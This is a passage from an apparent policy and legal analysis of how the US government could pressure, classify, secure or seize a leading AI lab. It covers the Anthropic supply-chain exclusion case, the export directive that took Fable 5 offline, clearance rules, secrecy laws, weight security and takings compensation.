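The Pentagon had also skipped the notice that section 4713 normally requires before a designation. The majority called this a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the memo, since Anthropic could have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about the company's access to installed models if officials had asked. But the correction might not have changed the result, because the majority thought Anthropic's influence through training was enough.

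The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Michael had written that the risk rose when Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press," which supports Lin's finding of retaliation. The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that officials acted only after it refused their terms. Both accounts fit the dates, because the refusal and the publicity came at the same time. Lin's account seems to better explain the government-wide ban and the attempted boycott. The narrower exclusion from Pentagon work might well have happened even if Anthropic had refused without publicity, because Hegseth had threatened it in private.

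Henderson thought that section 4713 requires malicious intent, just as section 3252 does. Kevin Frazier made a related criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision, while Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The practical objection is that labs generally train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading could let the Pentagon treat almost any lab as a manipulator and choose which to exclude. The secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but the court reviewed those findings with great deference.

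On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, and it was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its supply chain under section 4713, but the California injunction still blocks the wider measures.

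### What the dispute cost, and what competitors did

The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The direct loss was small, since the whole $200 million agreement was worth about two days of the company's revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026.

The company was more afraid of losing other customers. It estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a non-military project for the Food and Drug Administration. The March injunction stopped most of the measures within a month,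 so the forecast of billions in losses has not been tested. The government argued that Anthropic's growth in the following months showed the company had suffered little, but Lin gave that argument little weight because her injunction was already in force.

The remaining designation still gives contractors a reason to avoid Claude. They may use it outside their Pentagon work, but a firm that uses Claude throughout its business has to keep it out of that work. Contractors that rely on Anthropic's models risk breaching their government contracts or having to replace the models at short notice, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

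OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater," though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract. Hegseth's January memorandum also required every other lab that sold AI to the Pentagon to accept the "any lawful use" terms. Some OpenAI and Google employees nonetheless filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic, in their personal capacities.

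### The order that took Fable 5 offline

In June the government used a different power and got a much faster result. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the company received an export control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026). The directive applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

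The letter cited national security but gave no specific details, according to Anthropic's statement, quoted in Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Inosoft's *On official instructions, Anthropic Fable 5 is taken off the grid* (2026) identifies the Commerce Department as the sender and calls the suspension, which was temporary, the first time a leading provider had withdrawn a public model on a government's order.

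The directive went further toward absorption than anything the Pentagon did, because officials in effect decided whether Anthropic could release a model. They did this without a contract, a shareholding or the Defense Production Act. The rule on employees could matter even more to a lab's lead. If many of Norwood's best researchers are foreigners, an order that locks them out of its newest model could slow work on the next one. But an export directive can only withhold a model from people. This one gave the government no copy of Fable 5 and no right to use it, and it also cut off American customers.

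### Threats, exclusion and a lab with a real lead

Hegseth's two threats in February seem to contradict each other, since one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger. Lin took this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. She also noted that in April, weeks after the designation, the National Security Agency reportedly began deploying Mythos, Anthropic's new model.

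A government could consistently hold both views, because a product the military depends on is essential, and depending on it is dangerous if its maker might withhold it. This would explain a search for a second supplier, or even an order to keep delivering, but not why one part of the government adopted a new Anthropic model while another was removing the old ones.

The threat to use the Defense Production Act did not make Anthropic give in, and it helped the company in court, where Lin cited it as a sign that Hegseth considered Claude valuable. The threat of exclusion did not change Anthropic's terms either, but it had more effect on other companies. Contractors began looking for ways to drop Claude before any court had ruled, and other AI companies could see what might happen to them if they refused the Pentagon.

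Excluding a lab does little to help a government take over its lead. Anthropic still decided what to train and held its weights, while the Pentagon gave up access to its future models. Hegseth could accept that loss because he had other suppliers with comparable products. If the Pentagon excluded Norwood, the military would fall six months behind the best available technology, and possibly behind a foreign army that had caught up with Norwood. Officials therefore have more reason to compel a lab instead of excluding it when its lead is larger.

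No court has ruled on a Defense Production Act order to an AI lab, and the two Anthropic decisions offer limited guidance. The D.C. Circuit read a procurement law broadly and deferred to the secretary on national security, which would encourage a government defending such an order. But that case was about whether the Pentagon could stop buying a product, and judges might defer less if it were forcing a company to supply one. Lin's ruling on speech would protect a lab from punishment for criticizing the government in public, but it would help much less against an order that officials issued without hostile posts and applied to every lab on the same terms.

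## Security clearances and secrecy rules as a means of control

In June, the Commerce Department controlled Fable 5 by deciding who could use it. Security clearances could give the government the same kind of control over everything a lab makes, and for much longer. A clearance is an official decision that a person or company may have access to information classified for national security reasons. If the government classified Norwood's newest model, it could shut out the lab's engineers, directors and outside testers by denying them clearances.

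Executive Order 13526, which governs most classification, lets officials classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if the government or someone working for it produced it. A model that Norwood trains with its own money for its own customers does not obviously qualify, but a version it trains under a defense contract or on classified data probably does. Under current law, the government therefore usually gains control over a lab's secrets through a contract that the lab chose to sign.

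### How a company gets its clearance

The eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the government's online text of 32 C.F.R. Part 117, covers classified information that contractors receive from agencies or develop themselves. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, administers these rules for most companies.

Under the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it, and the company must need classified information for a legitimate government purpose. Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, the company has 20 days to upload its documents and 45 days to submit its key managers' clearance applications, according to Kitzman's (2025) DCSA briefing, *Getting a Facility Clearance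 & Considering FOCI*. DCSA has no deadline for its own decision and publishes no average time for facility clearances, according to the trade guide *Getting a Facility Clearance*. Anthropic's vetting took 18 months.

To qualify for a facility clearance, a company must be organized under American law and have its premises in the United States, so Google DeepMind's headquarters in London could not qualify. The company's senior manager, security officer and the official in charge of insider threats must get and keep clearances. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency can require clearances for other executives and directors, or let the board formally exclude them from classified information.

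These rules give officials some influence over who runs a lab. If Norwood's chief executive lost his clearance, the company would have to replace him or risk losing its facility clearance. The Defense Production Act, by contrast, does not let a president replace a chief executive.

Contractors have protection against arbitrary decisions. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, a legal body independent of DCSA, reviews the government's statement of reasons before officials can deny or revoke a contractor's clearance. Over one year it rejected 90 of 1,024 statements as factually or legally inaccurate, according to the *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) from ISOO, the office that oversees classification. An executive with only a temporary clearance has less protection, because officials can withdraw it without an appeal.

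Directors without clearances are a problem for a lab whose board is supposed to restrain it. If the directors chosen by Anthropic's trust had none, they could end up approving the budget for a training run without being able to learn what the run was for.

The rule on leaving the program could matter most. A company that loses its facility clearance, or asks to give it up, must return all its classified material or dispose of it as the agency instructs. That material would be drawings and test data for a radar manufacturer, but for Norwood it could include the model's weights. A lab that let its main model become classified could therefore lose possession of it without the government buying it or invoking a seizure statute. Training a separate model for classified work would be safer.

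### Foreign shareholders and customers

DCSA also checks for foreign ownership, control or influence. It asks whether a foreign interest has the power, even if unused, to direct the company's decisions in a way that could expose classified information or harm work on a classified contract. Officials consider the investor's home country and its record of espionage as well as the size of the stake.

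The usual remedy for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) depends on the foreign investor's rights, according to *FOCI Update*, a 2023 guide by the law firm White & Case. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) can add conditions to any remedy.

| Foreign holding | Usual remedy | What changes at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Minority stake, no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board names the shareholder and certifies every year that it has no access |
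| Minority stake with a right to a board seat | Security control agreement | At least one cleared American joins the board as an outside director |
| Control of the company | Special security agreement | The foreign owner keeps a minority of board seats, and access to the most sensitive information usually needs a separate national interest finding |
| Control of the company, with stricter separation | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared Americans approved by the government vote the foreign owner's shares |

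Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner still profits but gives up nearly all control of the company. It may keep a veto over steps such as selling the company. A government could therefore put a foreign-owned lab under American control without buying any shares.

Foreign investment in the leading labs would probably call for milder remedies. SoftBank of Japan is a large shareholder in OpenAI, and Anthropic has raised money from the state investment funds of Singapore and Qatar. Foreign money does not disqualify a lab, since Anthropic has a clearance. Anthropic's founders also hold a majority of votes on general matters, which makes it hard for any outside investor to take control. A board resolution should be enough for an investor with no board seat, unless the investor has other influence, such as a large loan or a contract for data centers. In that case DCSA could ask the lab to change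 or end the arrangement, or to rely less on foreign income.

A lab's foreign customers might cause more paperwork than its foreign shareholders. The government's form on foreign interests includes a question about agreements with foreign persons. According to ISOO's record, Jane Dinkel, who represents industry on the advisory committee, complained in March that the question is so broad that companies spend months collecting details of irrelevant commercial deals. A lab that sells subscriptions around the world would have an enormous number of these agreements. Companies also have only 30 days to report significant changes in foreign ownership or influence, which may be difficult for a lab whose shares trade every day.

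White & Case found that clearance cases involving foreign ownership generally took more than a year. DCSA now aims to finish vetting within 14 days of receiving a complete package in 90 percent of cases, and to have any remedies in place within 45 days on average. If DCSA met these targets, a lab's foreign investors would hardly delay its clearance.

### Clearing the staff

To see classified information, an employee needs a clearance at the right level, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know that information. The company may request clearances only for the smallest number of people its classified work requires, and it may not build up a reserve of cleared staff. Norwood therefore could not have its whole workforce cleared in case a takeover came.

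Contractors wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for Secret, according to the latest DCSA figures reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site. Of the 243 days, starting the case takes 20, investigating it takes 97, and deciding it takes 126.

Older official figures are lower because they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. On that measure, contractors waited 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). The averages across the executive branch were 205 and 92 days respectively, according to *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform. All these numbers deserve some caution because GAO, which audits the government for Congress, has found the official data on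 processing times insufficiently reliable.

A large lab's applications could also lengthen the wait. In March, DCSA had a backlog of about 3,000 undecided cases of the kind that Top Secret clearances require. If Norwood submitted 3,500 applications at once, it would more than double that backlog, unless officials moved the lab to the front and made other contractors wait.

Citizens can sometimes start sooner with temporary access, which normally lasts no more than a year. Officials may grant it only if they have found nothing adverse about the applicant.

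Foreign citizens cannot hold a clearance at all, according to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*. They can receive only a limited access authorization, which covers one program or project, goes no higher than Secret and ends when the work does. The eCFR manual allows it only in rare cases, when someone has unusual skills that are urgently needed for a contract and no suitable American is readily available. A leading researcher might meet that test, but the authorization excludes intelligence information and anything that officials have not approved for release to the person's home country. Officials would be very unlikely to give that approval for a Chinese citizen working on an American model.

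### What the delay would do to a lab of 5,000 people

Suppose Norwood employs 5,000 people and officials classify its newest model as Top Secret overnight. The estimate below combines official figures with several assumptions.

- Thirty percent of the staff are not U.S. citizens, and nobody has a clearance at the start. Both are assumptions.
- All 3,500 citizens apply on the first day and wait exactly the average of 243 days. In reality, some would finish earlier and some later.
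- Officials approve 98 percent of them. This is the government's figure for all clearance applications and reinvestigations, so the rate for first-time applicants could be lower.
- In the faster case, 80 percent of the citizens get temporary access within three months. This too is an assumption. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) estimates that about 80 percent of workers can start before their vetting ends, but that figure comes from incomplete data and includes jobs that involve no secrets.

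The table gives the number of people who could work on the model. It also shows the 1,000 researchers separately, assuming that half of them are foreign citizens.

| Group | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff, full clearances only | 0 | 0 | 3,430 |
| All staff, with temporary access | 2,800 | 2,800 | 3,430 |
| Researchers, full clearances only | 0 | 0 | 490 |
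| Researchers, with temporary access | 400 | 400 | 490 |

Temporary access makes a large difference in the first six months, but it doesn't help the foreign staff. After a year Norwood would have 69 percent of its workforce and less than half of its researchers. Lowering the classification to Secret would help little in the first six months, which is Norwood's whole lead, because the average wait of 197 days is still longer.

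The assumption about researchers is a guess, but some evidence supports a high figure. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker* studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top group working at American institutions, about 38 percent earned their first degrees in China and 37 percent in the United States. Where someone earned a first degree doesn't establish their citizenship, and some of the researchers from abroad have since become Americans. A lab's own records would be much better evidence, and officials should ask for them before classifying anything.

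Cleared staff also need an approved place to do classified work. Christopher Stolkey, an industry member of the advisory committee, said in March that approving a secure facility still takes 12 to 18 months. Approving a network takes 64 days on average, by DCSA's count. Stolkey's estimate may not apply to every kind of site, and since January contractors have been able to approve some of their own storage areas. But if it holds for Norwood's offices, many of the 3,430 people with clearances after a year would have no approved room for classified work.

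The machines could be a bigger obstacle because Norwood rents them. The data center's owner would need a clearance if its technicians could gain knowledge of the classified model, and Norwood would probably have to move other customers' work to different equipment or securely separate it from its own.

A government could avoid much of this delay by letting staff keep working while officials processed their clearance applications. Current rules do not allow that for classified information, so officials would have to classify the model in stages or obtain a new law with a grace period. They could also classify only the weights and a few methods, and clear a few hundred people to work on them. That would be quicker, but the remaining staff could no longer help when a training run went wrong.

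### Secrecy laws that do not depend on a contract

If Norwood refused government contracts, officials would need a law that covers information from private sources. The United States has had one for nuclear weapons since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act made information about designing and manufacturing these weapons, and about producing nuclear material, secret from the moment of its creation, whether it came from a government physicist or a private citizen. Lawyers call such information "born secret." It stays secret until officials release it, whereas other information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it.

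Officials relied on this rule in 1979 to obtain an injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer said he had used public sources. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the rule was compatible with free speech.

The current version of the act still covers only nuclear weapons, nuclear material and its use to produce energy. Officials could argue that a model able to produce a working bomb design contains secret nuclear information, so its weights fall under the act. That argument might succeed for one dangerous model, but it would not extend to the methods Norwood used to train it, or to a model whose nuclear knowledge had been removed.

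The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers inventions in any field, but only when someone applies for a patent. If a defense agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the head of the patent office orders the applicant to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it. The applicant can claim compensation. Anyone who violates the order can go to prison for up to two years.

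A lab can avoid this law by not applying for a patent. Weights and most training methods are easy to protect as trade secrets. The act could still cover a new chip design or a technique that Norwood wanted to license, but these are a small part of its lead.

To make AI information "born secret," Congress would have to define what the rule covers, which could be the weights of models above some level of capability or specific methods for training them. It would also have to apply the rule to private developers and name an agency that could release information. Without such an agency, every product launch might be a crime. The nuclear rules offer a partial model, because companies can obtain permits for access to secret nuclear data. A similar permit for AI would in practice be a license to run a lab, and the official who issued it would strongly influence what the lab trained and released.

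Defining which AI information is secret would be harder than it was for nuclear weapons. In 1946 the government had paid for nearly all the relevant work and employed most of the people who understood it. Thousands of people at several companies, in more than one country, now know how to train a large model. A law could still cover new weights and unpublished methods, but restricting techniques that foreign labs already use would be pointless. The law would also face a First Amendment challenge, especially if it stopped researchers from publishing papers. A ban on releasing weights might be easier to defend, since most people use weights to run software rather than to communicate ideas.

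### Protecting weights from a leading state

The best argument for secrecy is that a lab may lose its lead without it. A spy who copied Norwood's weights would give a rival the current model at once. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organization that often works for the U.S. government, define five levels of security by the kind of attacker a lab could probably stop at each level.

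| Level | Attacker that the lab could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Norwood would need level 5, the highest, if a leading state had made stealing its weights a top priority. Nevo and colleagues recommended keeping the weights on a small number of tightly controlled systems, giving fewer people access and protecting the weights even while the model is running. They expected a lab to need help from national security agencies to reach level 5. That gives a government a less confrontational way to gain influence over a lab, because a company that depends on officials to protect its weights will find it hard to refuse their conditions.

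Labs have since adopted some of these ideas. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve certain kinds of access to the weights. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. If Norwood let out no more than 10 megabits a second, a thief would need more than 18 days to copy two terabytes, giving the security team time to notice. Anthropic did not claim that this standard would stop the most capable states. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) used RAND's levels and recommended level 4 for a model that could fully automate its AI research, but level 4 would still give Norwood less protection than it needs.

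Clearances would help mainly against insiders. Investigators might find that an employee had large debts or an undisclosed connection to a foreign government, and they would keep checking after hiring. But clearances would not fix flaws in chips or in the software that runs a data center.

Government supervision does not guarantee good security either. In fiscal 2025, DCSA documented 815 security violations and more than 1,000 open vulnerabilities at cleared contractors, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). The agency carried out over 4,600 reviews that year with about 470 staff. These figures suggest that Norwood would need far more attention than DCSA gives an ordinary contractor. They are not evidence that cleared companies are less secure than others, since nobody inspects uncleared companies in the same way.

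### When secrecy is worth its cost

Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a foreign state steals Norwood's weights in the next year, and that full secrecy would halve it. A theft would wipe out the six-month lead. Secrecy would save Norwood 1.2 months of its lead on average, so it would not justify a longer delay. The percentages are invented, and secrecy would also protect methods useful for later models. But the risk of theft would have to be very high to justify stopping most of a lab's research for eight months while its staff waited for clearances.

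Losing foreign researchers could also help the rivals that secrecy is supposed to hold back. In 1950, American officials revoked the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, because they suspected him of Communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and became a leader of its missile program. A nondisclosure agreement might stop a former Norwood researcher from handing over code, but he would still remember what he had learned from failed experiments. Many researchers who lost access would probably stay in the United States and join other labs, but they would have much more reason to go abroad if the secrecy rules covered every American lab.

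Labs already keep their most valuable training methods from competitors, so secrecy rules would affect publication less than one might expect. The greater loss would be the safety research and new-model test results that labs do publish, because outsiders use them to check the companies' claims. Under strict secrecy, an outside tester would need a clearance as well as the lab's permission, and most foreign testers would be unable to take part.

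Secrecy would also make it harder for the public to learn about a disagreement between a lab and the government. In February, Anthropic could say openly which two uses it would not accept, so voters, employees and judges could form their own views. If those uses had involved a classified model, Amodei might have been able to say only that the company objected to something. Congress could reduce this problem by giving cleared members and inspectors a right to see the work, and by requiring officials to publish test results that would not help an attacker. It would have to write those rights into the secrecy law, because an agency that already controlled the information would have little reason to offer them later.

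## Seizure, compensation and government shareholdings

Orders and secrecy rules leave a lab privately owned, but a government can also seize the company or acquire shares in it. An American president would almost certainly need a statute to seize a lab. The government would then owe the owners the value of what it took, which for OpenAI or Anthropic is more than a trillion dollars. Shares can cost far less, or nothing if the company gives them away, but they do not necessarily give the government any say over what the lab trains.

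### The steel seizure of 1952

In the spring of 1952, during the Korean War, the American steelworkers' union was about to strike over wages. President Truman feared that a strike would interrupt the supply of weapons, so on April 8, a few hours before it was due to begin, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills as managers for the United States. The companies sued. A district judge ruled against the government three weeks later, but an appeals court let Sawyer keep the mills until the Supreme Court had heard the case.

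On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that the seizure was illegal. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorized this seizure, and when Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act in 1947, it had rejected a proposal to allow seizures in labor disputes. The president's role as commander in chief did not let him take private property at home to keep production going either. Truman returned the mills, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

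Congress had passed two laws that let Truman seize property under certain conditions, one of them the Defense Production Act. The government admitted that he had not met those conditions and said the Act's procedure was too slow for the crisis. A president who thought a lab was about to start a dangerous training run might also find it too slow.

Courts now rely less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories.

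1. The president acts with the authorization of Congress, express or implied. His power is then at its greatest, and courts will usually uphold what he does.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The result depends on the circumstances.
3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. He wins only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot restrict.

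Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. If a president seized Norwood without a statute, a court would probably put that seizure in the same category, because Congress later let the Defense Production Act's seizure power lapse and kept only narrower laws. The government would argue for the second category, since Congress has never decided whether a president may seize an AI lab. It could cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld a president's settlement of claims against Iran partly because Congress had long accepted such settlements. But Congress has no comparable history of accepting seizures of American companies.

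Winning in court might help Norwood less than it helped the steel companies, which got their mills back from the government after eight weeks in much the same condition. In eight weeks, officials could copy Norwood's weights and read its records of failed experiments. A judge could order officials to delete the copies, but they would still know what they had learned, so Norwood would need a restraining order within hours.

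### Laws that still allow the government to take possession

Three laws, all passed by Congress before any AI lab existed, could put a president in Jackson's first category if he met their conditions.

| Law | When it applies | What the government may take |
|---|---|---|
| Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, now 50 U.S.C. 3816 | A company refuses or fails to fill an order for articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or for atomic energy work | The company's plant, mine or other facility |
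| The industrial mobilization provision of Title 10, the code of military law | During war or when war is imminent, a company refuses to put a military order first, make what the order requires or sell at a reasonable price | A plant that makes arms or necessary military supplies, or that could readily be converted to make them |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, now 47 U.S.C. 606 | The president proclaims a state or threat of war; for radio, other national emergencies are enough | Use or control of communications facilities, or their closure |

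The first two laws apply only after a company has failed to fill an order, so officials cannot use them to take over Norwood if it does what the government asks. They mainly strengthen the government's position when it places an order. Their penalties, up to three years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000, are heavier than those under the Defense Production Act.

A lab could also argue that these laws do not cover its product. Section 18 refers to "articles or materials," while the Defense Production Act also mentions services. A copy of the weights on a drive looks somewhat like an article, but access to a model over the internet looks like a service. The government would have a better case under either law if it had ordered a copy of the weights and Norwood had refused.

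Even if the government won that argument, it might not gain much by seizing a plant. Norwood's own buildings are mostly offices, and its weights are on machines in data centers owned by other companies, which have not refused any order. Section 18 allows seizure of a facility belonging to the person who failed to fill the order, so officials would have to persuade a court that this includes rented machines. They would have an easier time with a lab that owns its data centers, as SpaceXAI does.

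Section 706 does not require a refusal, so it is more useful to a president who wants to act quickly. The Communications Act defines wire communication to include facilities and services incidental to sending signals by wire or cable. The government could argue that a data center answering customers' questions over the internet fits this definition. A training run would be much harder to fit, because it involves no communication with customers. A court might also apply the major questions doctrine and doubt that Congress gave presidents control of the AI industry in a law about telephones and radio. The power to close a facility may matter more than the power to run it, because a president who wanted only to stop Norwood would not need its staff to cooperate.

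Neither these laws nor the Defense Production Act lets officials make Norwood's researchers stay. The steel executives kept working after the government seized their mills in 1952, but they expected to get the mills back.

Another federal law, 28 U.S.C. 1498, lets the government use any patented invention without the owner's permission, and the owner can only claim compensation. The law would be powerful against a drug company but not against AI labs, which patent few of their methods.

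Congress could avoid all these difficulties by passing a law that named model weights, code and research records and said when the president could take them, though the government would still have to pay for them.

### What the government would owe

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Courts normally set this at fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the day of the taking. Because compensation is based on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, Norwood's shareholders would not receive more if its model helped win a war.

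Justice William Douglas used this rule against Truman in the steel case. He reasoned that only Congress may authorize a seizure, because a seizure creates a debt for the Treasury and only Congress can raise the money to pay it. His argument is stronger for a lab than for the mills, since a president who seized OpenAI could commit the country to paying more than it spends on its armed forces in a year.

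The press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI hoped to raise money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, though two investors cited in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) put the original target at $1.5 trillion. In November it raised money at $1.25 trillion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which cites CNBC. Anthropic ended its first day of trading worth about $1.3 trillion for the shares then outstanding, or $1.8 trillion fully diluted, according to The Paypers. The diluted figure includes shares that employees and investors have a right to receive later.

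| Valuation | 5 percent | 50 percent | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September target | $70 billion | $700 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| OpenAI, November funding round | $62.5 billion | $625 billion | $1.25 trillion |
| Anthropic, outstanding shares | $65 billion | $650 billion | $1.3 trillion |
| Anthropic, fully diluted | $90 billion | $900 billion | $1.8 trillion |

A government that took all of Anthropic would probably owe something close to the diluted figure, minus what option holders would have paid for their shares. Shareholders would also ask for the premium that buyers usually pay for control. Compensation includes interest from the date of the taking, which at 4 percent a year would add about $100 billion for OpenAI if the lawsuit lasted two years.

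Governments have seized about $500 billion in assets worldwide since 2020, according to the historian Nicholas Mulder, cited in a Reuters column by Mike Dolan. Taking OpenAI alone would cost two and a half times as much.

#### Compensation for secrets

A government might try to pay less by taking only a copy of the company's weights. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment protects trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data in order to sell its pesticides. A 1978 law let the agency use that data in reviewing competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public. The Court reasoned that the main value of a secret is the right to keep others from using it, so disclosure could take the owner's property even though the owner still had the data.

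Monsanto could claim compensation for data it had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality, but not for data it submitted after 1978, because by then it knew the terms and had accepted them in return for permission to sell its pesticides. Congress could similarly require labs to get a license to train large models, and make giving the government a copy of the weights a condition of the license. A lab that applied might then have no claim to compensation. Its lawyers would cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could exchange for part of the crop. The result might depend on whether a judge thought permission to train a frontier model was more like permission to sell pesticides or permission to sell raisins. Pesticides seem the closer comparison if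 the license is really about safety.

The compensation for a copy of Norwood's weights would depend on how officials used it. If they ran the model only for the government's own work, Norwood would lose one customer, and a fair price might be close to a license fee. If they gave the copy to Norwood's competitors, Norwood would lose its whole lead, and the compensation could approach the value of the company.

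#### Compensation for temporary possession

When the government takes a business for a limited time, it normally owes a fair rent. It is less clear who bears the operating losses. In 1943 the government took over coal mines to prevent a strike, and for about five months it ran one company's mine through the company's own managers. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) that this was a taking and that the company could recover $2,241.26, the cost of a wage increase that a government board had ordered. Four justices thought the government should bear the losses of any business it takes over, as a private operator would. Justice Stanley Reed, whose vote made the majority, thought it should pay only for losses that its own actions had caused.

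That disagreement would matter much more at a lab. Interfax-Ukraine reported that OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion in stock for its employees. If the government had run OpenAI for those three months, it would have owed the company at least $10.9 billion on the four justices' view. On Reed's view it would have owed only the losses its orders caused, such as any from turning away paying customers to free computing power for the army.

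The owners could also claim compensation for customers who did not come back. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) the Supreme Court held that the owner was owed payment for damage to its customer routes as well as rent for the building. Norwood would argue that its six-month lead was a similar asset, and that it had disappeared by the time the government returned the company. The government would reply that a rival might have caught up anyway, and no court has put a price on a technological lead.

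### How the threat of seizure changes the price

Investors who expect a seizure will pay less for a lab's shares unless they also expect full compensation. If a court then based compensation on the lower share price, the government would pay less because it had threatened to seize the lab.

Suppose Norwood would be worth $1,250 billion if nobody feared a seizure. Investors think there is a chance *p* that the government will take it. They expect to end up with only 80 percent of the official valuation, after years of delay and legal costs. If the official valuation is the market price just before the seizure, *P*, then that price must satisfy

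P = (1 − p) × 1,250 + p × 0.8 × P

which gives P = 1,250 × (1 − p) / (1 − 0.8p). The price appears on both sides because a lower price means lower compensation, which lowers the price again. If the court instead bases compensation on the $1,250 billion that Norwood would be worth without the threat, the price is 1,250 × (1 − 0.2p).

| Chance of seizure | Share value if compensation follows the market price | Share value if the court ignores the threat |
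|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $1,223 billion | $1,225 billion |
| 50 percent | $1,042 billion | $1,125 billion |
| 90 percent | $446 billion | $1,025 billion |

The two rules hardly differ while a seizure seems unlikely. Once investors are almost sure of one, the company loses nearly two-thirds of its value under the first rule, even though investors expect the seizure to take only a fifth of the price at the time.

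Courts try to follow the second rule. In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), the Supreme Court said that compensation should not reflect a loss in value caused by the prospect of the taking. The same principle can help the government. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Court decided that a tugboat's owner could not claim the part of its price that came from the government's own wartime demand. If Norwood's shares had risen because the Pentagon urgently needed its model, the government could ask a court to ignore some of that rise.

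It would be hard to tell how much of a fall in the company's value the threat had caused, because these valuations move so much anyway. A government lawyer could attribute almost any fall to the market. In early October, investors thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers. In November, after a company briefing and a fall in technology shares, some were considering a valuation of $1.1 trillion. The company then listed at about $1.5 trillion. On its first day of trading, the share price fell from a high of $115 to $97.17, which reduced the company's value by about $330 billion on the diluted share count.

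Officials can also reduce a lab's value without mentioning seizure. The Pentagon frightened some of Anthropic's customers by excluding the company, and the June export directive took its newest models offline. Shareholders normally bear the cost of lawful regulation. If a seizure followed, to recover those losses they would have to convince a judge that the earlier measures were part of a plan to buy the company cheaply.

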